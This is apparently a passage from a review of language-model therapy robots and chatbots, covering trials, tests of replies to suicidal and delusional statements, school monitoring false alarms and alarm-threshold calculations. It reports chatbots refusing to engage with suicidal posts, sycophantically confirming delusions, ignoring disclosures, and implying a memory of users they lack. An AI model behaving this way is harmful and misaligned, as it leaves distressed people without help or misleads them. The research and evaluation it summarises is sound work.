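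VITA replaced most of the script with a language model, GPT-3.5. Seventeen employees of a technology company met with a QTrobot for about ten minutes once a week for four weeks. After each answer, a separate program used the employee's facial expression and how long he or she had spoken to decide whether the robot should summarize, ask a follow-up question or request another memory. The language model then wrote the robot's response.

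Scores rose on four of the six scales of a well-being questionnaire, including personal growth and self-acceptance. The study had no comparison group, so the attention, the exercises or an easier month at work could explain the improvement. In interviews, most employees were impressed by how well the robot followed what they said, but several felt that it lacked an emotional response. One did not feel "understood as a person", and another found "no real empathy".

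The prompts may partly explain this. In the example conversation they print, Spitale and colleagues prompt the model to summarize what the person shared, pose a follow-up question or ask for a new episode, but not to respond to a feeling. A different prompt might have produced warmer replies, though possibly also more statements like the one about feeling powerless.

Eleven of the same 17 employees later joined a focus group, so their opinions add detail about VITA but are not independent evidence. They rated seven exchanges based on situations that had recurred in the sessions. In one, an employee is proud of having baked a cake, and the robot asks for the main ingredients. Six people thought this inappropriate or barely appropriate, mostly because it had nothing to do with how the baker felt, while three thought the robot was taking an interest. Seven approved when the robot asked a new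 aunt what made her grateful for her nephew's birth.

Everyone objected when the robot referred to a successful colleague as "he" without knowing the colleague's gender. One woman said in her interview that she had told the robot she was giving a presentation, and it understood that someone called Dave had given it. This was probably a speech recognition error, but she experienced it as an example of gender inequality. A patient hears only the reply, so they cannot tell which part of the software went wrong.

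The employees wanted more empathy, but some clinicians object to a machine that claims to have any. One of the psychologists who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues described phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive when a model uses them. A robot can avoid much of this conflict by talking about the patient instead of itself. For example, it can say "That sounds exhausting" to show that it has registered what the patient said, without claiming to feel anything.

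In *Between roots and algorithms*, Peters (2025) compared 24 people who had a session with ChatGPT 4.5 acting as an art therapist to ten who met a human art therapist online. The human therapists were better at making people feel understood, and ratings of ChatGPT varied more. With ChatGPT, the picture also became "a purely analytical object" and was no longer something that two parties explored together. The groups were small and unequal, and the questionnaire was not standardized. Still, the painting robot could plausibly fail in the same way, discussing the grey figure accurately and at length without helping the teenager find out what it means to her.

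### The California trial

In the 15-day home study by Kian and colleagues at the University of Southern California, one group of students used the robot Blossom, another used the chatbot, and a third filled in worksheets on a web page. The robot and the chatbot used the same language model, GPT-3.5. In each session, students either questioned an unhelpful thought or looked for ways to cope with a problem. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the remaining seven.

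| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| General distress, day 1 to day 15 | 67.4 to 58.6 | No significant change | 64.1 to 46.3 |
| Compulsory days with a significant fall in anxiety after the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average number of optional days used | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Distress fell most over the two weeks among people using the worksheets, which could not reply. The robot had a short-term advantage, since its users more often felt calmer at the end of a session than at the beginning.

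The evidence that the robot worked better than the chatbot is weak, although the table makes the difference look clear. Kian and colleagues tested the change in distress separately within each group. For the chatbot, the 95% confidence interval ran from an 11-point rise to a 15-point fall, which includes the 9-point fall in the robot group. Robot users also began the study more anxious than chatbot users, so their anxiety had further to fall. In an analysis that adjusted for anxiety before each session, students ended about six points lower with the robot and about seven points lower with the chatbot than with worksheets, so the conversation seems to have mattered at least as much as the robot's body.

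The trial is also one of the few robot studies to describe a check on every generated reply. Before a reply reached the screen, the system gave GPT-3.5 the conversation and the proposed text and required a yes or no answer to the question "is the following advice given by the therapist problematic?" The system filtered out any reply that got a "yes". The researchers chose the prompt that did best on more than 200 examples of inappropriate replies they had written. In a pilot with 15 people, the language model had produced nothing problematic.

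The results do not include how many replies the check blocked or how many of the 200 examples it caught, so it is unclear whether it protected the students or had no harmful replies to block. The prompt also has a more basic limit because it is about advice. If a student hinted at suicide and the robot responded with a tip about planning the week, the check might approve the reply because the tip is harmless as advice. A model that misses a hint when writing a reply may also miss it when reviewing one. A better prompt would have the model first identify what the student disclosed and then judge whether the reply dealt with it.

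Two clinicians read a random sample of about 10% of the robot and chatbot transcripts. They judged from experience, without a scoring guide, whether the model followed the exercise. They were largely positive, saying that the model started the exercises properly, worked with the students and explained psychological ideas where that helped. The model often left the worksheet's structure, its main departure from the exercise, to deal with what a student needed at that moment, which the clinicians compared to ordinary therapy.

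This is useful evidence that the model could conduct the exercises, but it is little evidence about rare, serious errors. Judging by the students' average use, there were roughly 280 sessions with the robot or chatbot, so the sample had about 28 transcripts. If one session in a hundred had contained a harmful reply, there would be about a 75% chance that the clinicians saw no harmful replies. They were also not looking specifically for missed distress.

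Several students said that the robot or chatbot tried to end conversations too early. One robot user said that "it always suggested to calm down", whatever the problem was. Some students in both groups felt worse after going over their worries, and some thought that the system ignored what they told it. One chatbot user reported leaving the session more upset, with negative thoughts about issues that had not been on their mind before.

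The model also sometimes ended with a phrase such as "Let's talk about this next time", although it retained nothing between sessions. Some students believed that it remembered them. Finding that the robot has no record of the last conversation may be much harder for a patient who finally described an assault than for a student who has to explain an exam again.

Kian and colleagues noticed that robot users criticized the language model much less than chatbot users did, even though both groups used the same model. They attribute this to the robot's physical presence, including its breathing movements and head tilts. The finding is encouraging for getting students to do their homework, but it also raises a safety concern. Patients who are fond of a robot, and who may tell it more over the weeks, could be less likely to report that it answered them badly.

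### Replies to suicidal and delusional statements

The coaching studies and the California trial all screened out people with more severe depression, so the evidence on replies to suicidal or delusional statements comes from text chatbots. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4o expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Larger and newer models did so too. The researchers suspected sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

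*AI and Suicide Prevention* points out that tests of this kind quickly become outdated, since companies may have fixed the problems by the time a paper appears. Two studies from 2026 include more recent models, and both distinguish recognizing a problem from responding to it well.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used another model to judge whether each reply engaged with the post, and then to check it for 29 possible faults, such as inattention, stigma and uncritical agreement. Without special instructions, the small model Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on their source. GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, and most of the others refused almost none.

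The models rarely refused to respond, but 18% to 64% of their replies to posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts had at least one fault, depending on the model. The main fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed.

The researchers then changed the instructions. When they told a model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, it was more likely to engage, but its replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes worse. A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and faults. In a crisis, the protocol prioritized immediate safety, crisis services and contact with trusted people. For less acute concerns, it called for validation and a direct question about safety. In ordinary cases, it called for empathy without needless escalation.

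Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals inside the models. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing by comparing a model's activity on harmless requests with its activity on harmful requests unrelated to suicide. The results suggest that the same pattern contributes to refusals when people disclose suicidal thoughts, so a model may treat a plea for help somewhat like a dangerous request. When the researchers suppressed the pattern in two models, refusals fell, but in several cases the replies became riskier.

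In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in longer conversations. They had a language model play 30 invented people, based on real cases, who grew more distressed over 16 turns and finally mentioned harming themselves or others. Each person had two versions, one with a delusional belief and one without. Another model scored 4,200 conversations on whether the chatbot confirmed the delusion and whether it directed the person to help. Human raters largely agreed with these safety scores.

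Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 41% to 61%. During the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, tried at least once to direct the person to help in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those in which the person was delusional.

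The weaker models detected the distress. When asked, they rated it as moderate in most of the final turns, with or without a delusion, but they still went along with the story. A person who believes that self-harm serves a spiritual purpose might get a reply that treats it as meaningful. Asking the models to assess distress before replying did not solve this problem. Having them check for a delusion and then plan how to respond helped more, but OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns in this check.

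The safer models had different weaknesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed people's emotions more than GPT-5.5 did, although human raters and the scoring model agreed only modestly on what counted as dismissive. Therapists treating psychosis try to take a patient's fear seriously without confirming the belief behind it. A robot that bluntly corrects a frightened patient may lose the patient's trust, even if the correction is accurate.

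Reports from real users show why the question is urgent. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 accounts by people who believed that a chatbot had contributed to a mental health harm. Because these people chose to come forward, their accounts don't show how common the problem is, and the study was not designed to establish whether the chatbots caused the harm.

### From chatbots to robots

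Findings about the wording of chatbot replies apply most directly to robots, because a robot like Blossom reads aloud the text that a chatbot would display. If the language model writes a reply endorsing a delusion, the robot will say it in a friendly voice. The lesson about instructions probably applies too. If the teenager's robot passes its language model a note that she may be at risk, the model will also need instructions on what a clinician would want it to say.

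The percentages from these chatbot tests do not carry over to therapy robots, because the chatbots received complete written messages, whereas a robot receives a transcript that may contain errors or stop at a pause. Posts on a suicide forum are also more explicit than most of what patients say in a painting session. On the other hand, a therapist in a clinic may be in the next room, which no chatbot test takes into account.

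Privacy concerns could lead clinics to use open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. Cooney and Menezes recommend processing patients' data on the robot where possible, and the Cambridge team analyzed children's stories with a small open model for a similar reason. But all four open-weight models tested by Aquilina and colleagues confirmed delusions far more often than the two commercial ones. Newer open models may do better, but a clinic would need to test the specific model it can run.

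A delayed reply matters more from a robot in the room than from a chatbot. The filter in VITA slowed the robot's answers, a delay that Spitale and colleagues accepted for safety. Someone typing to a chatbot may hardly notice a few seconds' wait, but if the teenager has just said that the figure is herself, the same silence from a robot looking at her could seem like shock. The robot could say "Thank you for telling me" at once and check the rest of its reply while she listens.

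A robot's gestures can also contradict its words. Blossom tilted its head gently from side to side whenever it spoke. That movement suits a tip about exam stress, but it might look oddly playful during a question about suicide. Tests of the text alone would not detect the problem, so researchers would have to watch the robot deliver the reply.

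## What misses and false alarms cost

How cautious a robot should be about the grey figure depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do. Researchers foresee most of the harms described in the literature on therapy robots but have not yet observed them. The best-documented false alarms over creative work come from non-robotic software that scans students' writing and pictures for signs of danger.

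### Misses

If the robot treats the painting as harmless while the teenager is in danger, she gets help later than she could have. She may have to wait half an hour for a therapist to return, and a patient who uses a robot at home may have to wait until her next appointment. Cooney and Menezes anticipate delayed help as one of the dangers of an art therapy robot, but the robot trials described earlier did not measure it.

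A miss can also mislead the therapist. If the robot reports a calm session, she may give the painting less attention than she would have without a report.

There is some evidence that people feel unheard, at least mildly. Some students in the California trial thought the system ignored what they told it. A patient who has worked up the courage to show someone a painted injury may not try again, so one miss can lead to others.

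Misses are hard to count because they leave no record and usually come to light only if the patient later tells somebody or comes to harm. Someone can check a false alarm the same day, so most of the evidence below concerns false alarms. This doesn't mean misses are rarer or less serious.

### False alarms

Besides unneeded medicine, Cooney and Menezes foresee several kinds of stigma. Other people could learn that someone had been in therapy with a robot. A care home might use the robot's inferences to look for "problematic" residents. A painting kept in a cupboard could remind people of a past problem years later. Patients who fear that the robot will pass on their feelings may try to hide them, and worry more as a result. Cooney and Menezes acknowledge that disclosure can also help, since people who see a patient's emotions in a painting may treat the patient with more understanding.

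Cooney, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Dementia Patients by Care Robots*, extend the worry to people with dementia, whom a robot might treat badly because of inadequate software or outside interference. They propose that the robots use explicit models of what causes a patient's behavior, and that people audit the robots' reports. These are sensible precautions against predicted harms.

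### Student work flagged by school software

Gaggle, an American company, sells software that monitors school accounts and school-issued devices around the clock. In *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, Bryan and Lurye (2025) describe how an algorithm looks for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to the company's human reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious. About 1,500 school districts use the software to monitor some 6 million students. Other products may have fewer checks. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies and found that ten reported using AI to flag students' activity, while only six reported having a human review team.

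*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework, even though Gaggle's process includes human review before an alert goes out. The alerts covered many kinds of safety concern, so these figures don't give a positive predictive value for self-harm. The analysis also could not count misses.

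Several of the false alarms involved creative work. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged photography students' pictures as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' online storage. The school called the students to the principal's office, and those who had kept backups could show that the software was wrong. In Vancouver, Washington, a principal called in a student over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The student told reporters she was glad the school was being safe but found it "a bit much". Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024) cites a New York Times report from Missouri, where students described an alert over an Oscar Wilde comedy. An administrator there arrived one morning to find 26 alerts triggered by students researching suicide for a class.

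The Missouri report also includes a much more harmful false alarm. Police went to a girl's home at night because of words on her school laptop. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* recounts that it took a few minutes to establish that they came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life". A robot would make the same mistake if it raised an alarm about immediate danger when the grey figure represented the bad winter two years ago.

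Students who make more art may attract more alerts. About 10% of students in the Vancouver district were the subject of a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024, compared with about one in four at its arts school. The gap could be due to dark stories and pictures, greater distress among the students, or more time spent on school accounts. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

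The harm a false alarm does depends largely on who responds to it. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for mental health examinations. Lurye does not report how many of these were mistakes, but an attorney she interviewed said many children remember such examinations as traumatic. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke in a chat with friends, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by the public broadcaster WHYY, 44% of teachers said police had contacted at least one student at their school because of flagged behavior.

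Monitoring students can also breach their confidence, even without a false alarm. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. The alert may well have been correct about the self-harm. A Durham teacher who did not know the school used Gaggle promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and the software passed a student's private writing to school officials. Durham's board voted to drop Gaggle in 2023. In Vancouver, the district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, at least six of which may have outed their authors to school staff.

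Some students respond to monitoring by keeping quiet. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) warned that it could make students hesitate to search for help on school devices. Bryan and Lurye later met a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, who had stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A Vancouver counselor found the software good at catching suicide and self-harm but said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". These individual accounts do not show how common the reaction is, but they make it more plausible that a patient would stop painting injuries after the robot had reported one.

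Nine current and former Lawrence students sued their district in August 2025. Their complaint, quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, alleges that administrators made one student describe every image in her art portfolio. It also alleges that the software Gaggle often intercepted students' requests for mental health help before a teacher, counselor or parent could read them. If that is true, a false alarm could cause the delay in getting help that the software is meant to prevent.

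No court has yet decided whether the monitoring was lawful. In spring 2026, a federal judge dismissed some claims and defendants but let the constitutional claims against the district continue. *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*, in The Lawrence Times, reports that she also ruled that the district's switch to a similar product, ManagedMethods, did not end the case. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that the judge later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. The payment was a penalty for how the district handled public records requests, not for the software's errors. A jury trial on the main claims is due in January 2027.

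Lawrence school officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a Vancouver counselor valued even false alarms because they let her meet students she hadn't known. One middle school student near Seattle, who may have been a trafficking victim, deliberately typed messages that staff would see. But Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one additional counselor.

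Detection also achieves little if adults do not act on it. Schools in Owasso received nearly 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 168 of them for harassment. A student there died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. It is unclear whether any of the alerts concerned this student.

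A therapy robot's false alarms could be less harmful than this software's, because the patient has agreed to therapy and the alerts can go to a therapist who knows the patient instead of a principal or the police. But patients expect more privacy in therapy than on a school laptop, so an unwarranted report may feel like a worse betrayal.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

When real danger is rare, most of an accurate robot's alarms can still be false. In an invented example, suppose a robot with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% takes part in 1,000 sessions, and the patient is at acute risk in 2% of them.

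| | Patient at acute risk | Patient not at acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot raises an alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Robot raises no alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 25%. Even with a specificity of 95%, false alarms outnumber correct ones because the 5% of non-cases wrongly flagged come from a much larger group than the 80% of cases correctly flagged. The Cambridge story-scoring model had a similarly low value, 24%, for the same reason.

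The calculation is easier to adapt using odds. Before the robot reacts, the odds of acute risk are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm is 16 times as likely when the patient is at risk (80%) as when the patient is not (5%). Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio, called the positive likelihood ratio, gives odds of 16 to 49 after an alarm.

The same robot's alarms would be far more reliable where more patients are at acute risk. If 20% of patients were at acute risk, as might happen on a ward for people in crisis, 80% of the alarms would be correct. In a coaching program where 0.2% were at acute risk, only 3% would be correct. A developer who advertises a positive predictive value therefore also needs to state the base rate used to calculate it.

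An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example, an alarm raises the probability of acute risk from 2% to 25%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.4%. A therapist could reasonably hold 65 short conversations to find 16 patients in danger, but sending police to 65 homes would be much harder to defend.

### Predicting suicide and self-harm

The invented figures are, if anything, generous compared with the findings of research on suicide prediction. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The algorithms mostly used health records, insurance claims and national registries to predict who would later harm themselves or die by suicide.

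| Outcome and study design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The 82% sensitivity comes from studies that selected people who had harmed themselves and compared them with people who had not, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy. Cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, are closer to what a clinic would face. In those studies, the algorithms classified as low risk more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

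The pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, compared with 16 for the invented robot. Spittal and colleagues calculated that, at a base rate of 2%, a ratio of 10 gives a positive predictive value of 17%, and a ratio of 20 gives 29%. They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment, and are no better than older risk scales. For patients treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommend assessing everyone's needs, treating the risk factors that can change and providing proven aftercare, whatever an algorithm predicts.

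Only three of the 53 studies had a low overall risk of bias. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2025) also call for more rigorous research and for existing models to be tested on outside data.

These results apply only partly to a robot in a session. The algorithms forecast events over periods from 30 days to more than a year, whereas the robot would be looking for immediate danger. A patient who tells it that she has a plan provides more direct evidence than a list of old diagnoses. But a robot that used one dark painting to predict harm over the next few months would be trying to do what algorithms do badly with far more information. Forecasting over a shorter period does not solve this problem, because fewer people come to harm in that time. Among patients discharged from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks.

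### When to raise an alarm

To decide whether to raise an alarm, a robot needs an estimate of the probability *p* that the patient is in danger, and a judgment about the cost of a miss, C_miss, and the cost of a false alarm, C_false. Both costs are measured relative to the correct action in the same situation, which has a cost of zero.

Expected cost of silence = p × C_miss

Expected cost of an alarm = (1 − p) × C_false

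The robot should raise an alarm when silence has the higher expected cost, so when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9%, and if a miss is 100 times as bad, about 1%.

With a threshold of 1% and a base rate of 2%, every patient is above the threshold before the session starts. The robot's task is then to identify the patients it can safely leave alone. It does this in the example, where the probability falls to 0.4% when the robot raises no alarm.

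The cost ratio also determines how sensitive developers should make the robot. The next table compares three invented sensitivity settings over the same 1,000 sessions, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | 1 | 245 | 345 | 255 |
| 80% and 95% | 4 | 49 | 449 | 89 |
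| 40% and 99.5% | 12 | 5 | 1,205 | 125 |

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the most sensitive setting is best, even though 245 of its 264 alarms are false. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful, the middle setting is best. Nobody has measured this ratio for a therapy robot, and choosing it is partly a moral judgment, so clinicians and patients should set it rather than accept a developer's default.

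The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, which is unrealistic. The 245th false alarm does more harm than the first if the therapist has stopped reading the alarms, because she will then miss the correct ones too. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a RAND Corporation report on school monitoring, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention where there are too few counselors. The most sensitive setting is therefore best only if someone has time to respond to all 264 alarms.

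The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers, so each kind of response needs its own threshold. A discreet message to a therapist in the next room does little harm if it is wrong, so a threshold near 1% may be reasonable. A call to the police or to a patient's family can do lasting harm, as the school cases show, and needs much stronger evidence.

### The Halmstad alert rule

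Cooney and Menezes suggest that their painting robot alert a caregiver when a patient behaves in an extreme way. To avoid mistaken judgments, they would limit alerts to patients already known to be at risk and to cases where the robot is "highly certain" of its inference, "as in significant hypothesis testing". Their examples are probabilities below one in twenty, one in two hundred and one in a thousand.

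If "highly certain" means a 95% probability of danger, that threshold is correct only when a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. At the stricter thresholds of 99.5% and 99.9%, a false alarm would have to be 199 or 999 times as bad. Few clinicians would accept even a ratio of 19 to 1 when a miss could mean a death, and there is no sign that Cooney and Menezes intended it.

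Such a robot would also hardly ever raise an alarm. To get from a base rate of 2% to a probability of 95%, it would need evidence 931 times as likely from a patient in danger as from one who is not. The invented robot's alarms are only 16 times as likely. A clear statement of a plan might be strong enough evidence, but a grey figure with red arms would not be.

A significance level, however, does not give the probability that a patient is in danger after an alarm, which also depends on the base rate and the robot's sensitivity. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the patient is not in danger, and calculates how often evidence at least this extreme would appear if that were true. A robot that used a 5% level would raise a false alarm for one in twenty of the patients who are not in danger. The invented robot with 95% specificity has this false alarm rate, and only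 a quarter of its alarms are correct.

Two developers could therefore follow the same sentence and build very different robots. One that waited for 95% certainty would almost never speak up, while one that used a 5% significance level would raise 49 false alarms in 1,000 sessions. If the second robot tested every remark separately, it would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in a session with 40 harmless remarks, assuming that its errors were independent. At a 0.1% level, the chance would be 4%, which is a good argument for stricter levels if the robot tests remark by remark.

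Letting the robot act only when a patient has a known risk is easier to defend, because it accounts for the base rate. The same picture is stronger evidence of danger from a patient who harmed herself last month than from one with no such history. But this rule doesn't help a teenager who has never told anyone, and it works less well if the clinic withholds a patient's history from the robot for privacy.

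There is still a reasonable case for requiring strong evidence before the robot raises an alert. If it wrongly reports a patient, she may never again trust it or her therapist with a painful picture. Even a correct alert reveals something private, as the Durham case shows. A therapist who receives few alarms is also more likely to take each one seriously.

The formula can account for lost trust. Suppose that half of the patients whom the robot wrongly reports stop confiding in anyone, and that one in ten of those is later in danger that they would otherwise have disclosed. Each false alarm then causes an average of 0.05 later misses. If false alarms did no other harm, a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would be about 5%. That is several times higher than 1%, but still far below 95% even though these assumptions are pessimistic.

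Cooney and Menezes also propose safeguards that would reduce the harm when the robot fails to raise an alarm. The robot would check its inferences with the patient, and it could record what she said about her painting for a therapist to review. If the therapist reads that record the same afternoon, a missed alarm delays help by a few hours instead of a few weeks. A higher threshold for raising an alarm is therefore reasonable for lasting sadness, but not for acute danger, because the patient may have gone home before anyone reads the record.

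Requiring near-certainty makes most sense for actions that go beyond the treatment team, such as calling a patient's family. That standard is far too strict for a message to the therapist next door. The robot can often ask the patient a question before doing either.

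## When and how a robot should hand over to a clinician

A robot that sees a worrying painting can carry on, ask the patient about it or call a clinician. The choice is safer if a human has already decided that the patient can be alone with a robot, and a mistake does less harm if a human reads the record soon afterwards. A clinic therefore has to plan for hand-over before, during and after the session.

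### Screening before the first session

*Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2022) combined three studies of what people want from a robot coach. In the last study, two human coaches and three people who had tried the Pepper coach watched a demonstration and edited a script for it. The mindfulness coach asked what Pepper would do if it met someone who was suicidal, self-harming or in danger. The group concluded that human practitioners should screen users for warning signs before they use the robot, because it may not be able to recognize these signs.

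Axelsson and colleagues are stricter than the group was. They want robots to coach only people without clinical needs, and they object to having a robot deal with any mental health crisis. Five people are a small basis for such a rule, and none of them had seen a robot overlook a suicidal user. But the California home study independently applied a similar restriction, excluding students with more severe depression.

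A therapy clinic can't simply copy this rule, because many of its patients have the conditions that coaching studies exclude. For *Generative AI and Creative Mediums for Youth's Emotion Regulation*, Yoo, Munoz Lopez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 American clinicians, seven of them art therapists, about software that generates pictures and stories for young patients. The clinicians thought it might help neurodivergent patients and those who keep their feelings to themselves, but not those with depression or paranoia. They feared that vivid, unpredictable images could trigger trauma or reinforce harmful thinking. A clinic that applied this advice to a painting robot would have to exclude a large share of the people who come to art therapy.

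Clinics should therefore use screening to decide whether each patient sees the robot at all and how closely a human will supervise. The teenager's therapist might leave her alone with the robot in a calm month and stay in the room after a bad week. This requires a short conversation before every session, because someone who was well in September may be in danger by November.

The therapist also needs to know whether the patient can answer a question about safety. For *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*, Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with parents and professionals who support children with developmental language disorder, which affects about one in fourteen children at school entry, and children whose families were forced to migrate. Participants wanted an adult to help with the conversation when a child had the language disorder.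 For children from displaced families, they stressed trust and sensitivity to language and culture. A child who doesn't understand the question may say "yes, I'm safe" to please the robot, so an adult should stay with that child.

### Live supervision, alerts and logs

DREAM, a European research project, developed robots with supervised autonomy for children with autism. According to Cooney and Menezes, the robots were meant to help children practice taking turns, imitating others and paying attention to the same thing as another person. The robot selected its next action based on its sensor data about the child.

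Supervised autonomy suits exercises with a small set of correct responses. If the robot fails to detect that a child has copied its wave, the therapist sees the mistake at once and corrects it. An open conversation about a painting is harder to supervise because the therapist hears each reply at the same time as the patient. She could approve each sentence first, but the patient would have to wait, and if she did this for a whole session, the robot would save her no time.

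Alerts take less of a therapist's time than watching the session, since she can do other work until one arrives. But the robot has to detect the problem first, and a therapist who is watching might see something its software missed.

Staff can catch such misses by reading the log afterwards, but by then the patient has heard the robot's reply. The best-known example is the 2025 trial of Therabot, a text chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The trial gave access to 106 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Because staff supervised the chatbot, the trial's good results do not show that it would be safe alone.

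In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), researchers checked by hand every night what children had said to a robot in their homes. The children often gave the robot richer answers than they gave their parents, so the robot's logs may have contained things that no adult in the house had heard. With a nightly check, a child may still wait most of a day for a response.

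Therapists can also use logs to spot patterns that no single session would show. One coach in the Pepper discussion asked what would happen if a user rated their mood as 1 every week of an eight-week program. A robot that assessed each week separately might never raise an alarm, but a therapist who saw eight low scores in a row would want to talk to the patient.

### Continue, check or call

The threshold in the previous section applies when the robot must either stay silent or raise an alarm. The robot can also check by asking the patient whether she is safe, but this has its own drawbacks.

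As before, let a needless call to the clinician cost 1 unit, and let continuing with a patient in danger cost 100. Suppose that every check costs 0.1 for the interruption and that the check fails to uncover the danger in one of every five patients who are in danger. A failed check is as bad as continuing, so it adds an average of 20 units for each patient in danger. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected costs are:

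Continue: 100p

Check: 0.1 + 20p

Call: 1 − p

The robot should take the action with the lowest expected loss. Continuing and checking have equal expected losses when 100p = 0.1 + 20p, which gives p = 0.1/80, or about 0.13%. Checking and calling have equal expected losses when 0.1 + 20p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.9/21, or about 4.3%. The robot should continue when p is below 0.13%, check when p is between the two values and call when p is above 4.3%. If it could not check, it should call once p exceeds about 1%.

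In the invented clinic from the previous section, a session that the robot judged safe still carried a 0.4% risk. At that level, the expected loss is 0.43 units if the robot continues, 0.19 if it checks by asking the patient a question, and almost 1 if it calls a clinician. The robot should therefore check even when there has been no alarm. Over 1,000 sessions, calling a clinician after the 65 alarms and continuing in the other 935 sessions gives a total expected loss of 449 units. Checking in those 935 sessions instead roughly halves the total, to about 223.

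The best action also depends on where the robot works. The table applies the rule to the same invented robot in the three settings from the previous section.

| Setting | Patients at acute risk | Risk after an alarm | Best action | Risk without an alarm | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching program | 0.2% | 3% | Check | 0.04% | Continue |
| Outpatient clinic | 2% | 25% | Call | 0.4% | Check |
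| Crisis ward | 20% | 80% | Call | 5% | Call |

On the crisis ward, the robot should call a clinician even when it has noticed nothing, so it shouldn't be alone with these patients. In the coaching program, an alarm is enough reason for the robot to ask a question, but not yet to call a clinician. Human screening matters so much because it can change which row of the table applies to a robot.

These results depend on invented costs, and the assumption about failed checks is especially uncertain. Some patients will deny that they are in danger, as the girl in Phillips's hospital group seems to have done. If half of the patients in danger gave a reassuring answer, the robot should check only when the risk is between 0.2% and 1.8%, and call a clinician when it is higher. But for the clinic patient with a 0.4% risk, a check would still be worthwhile even if it uncovered only a quarter of the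 cases.

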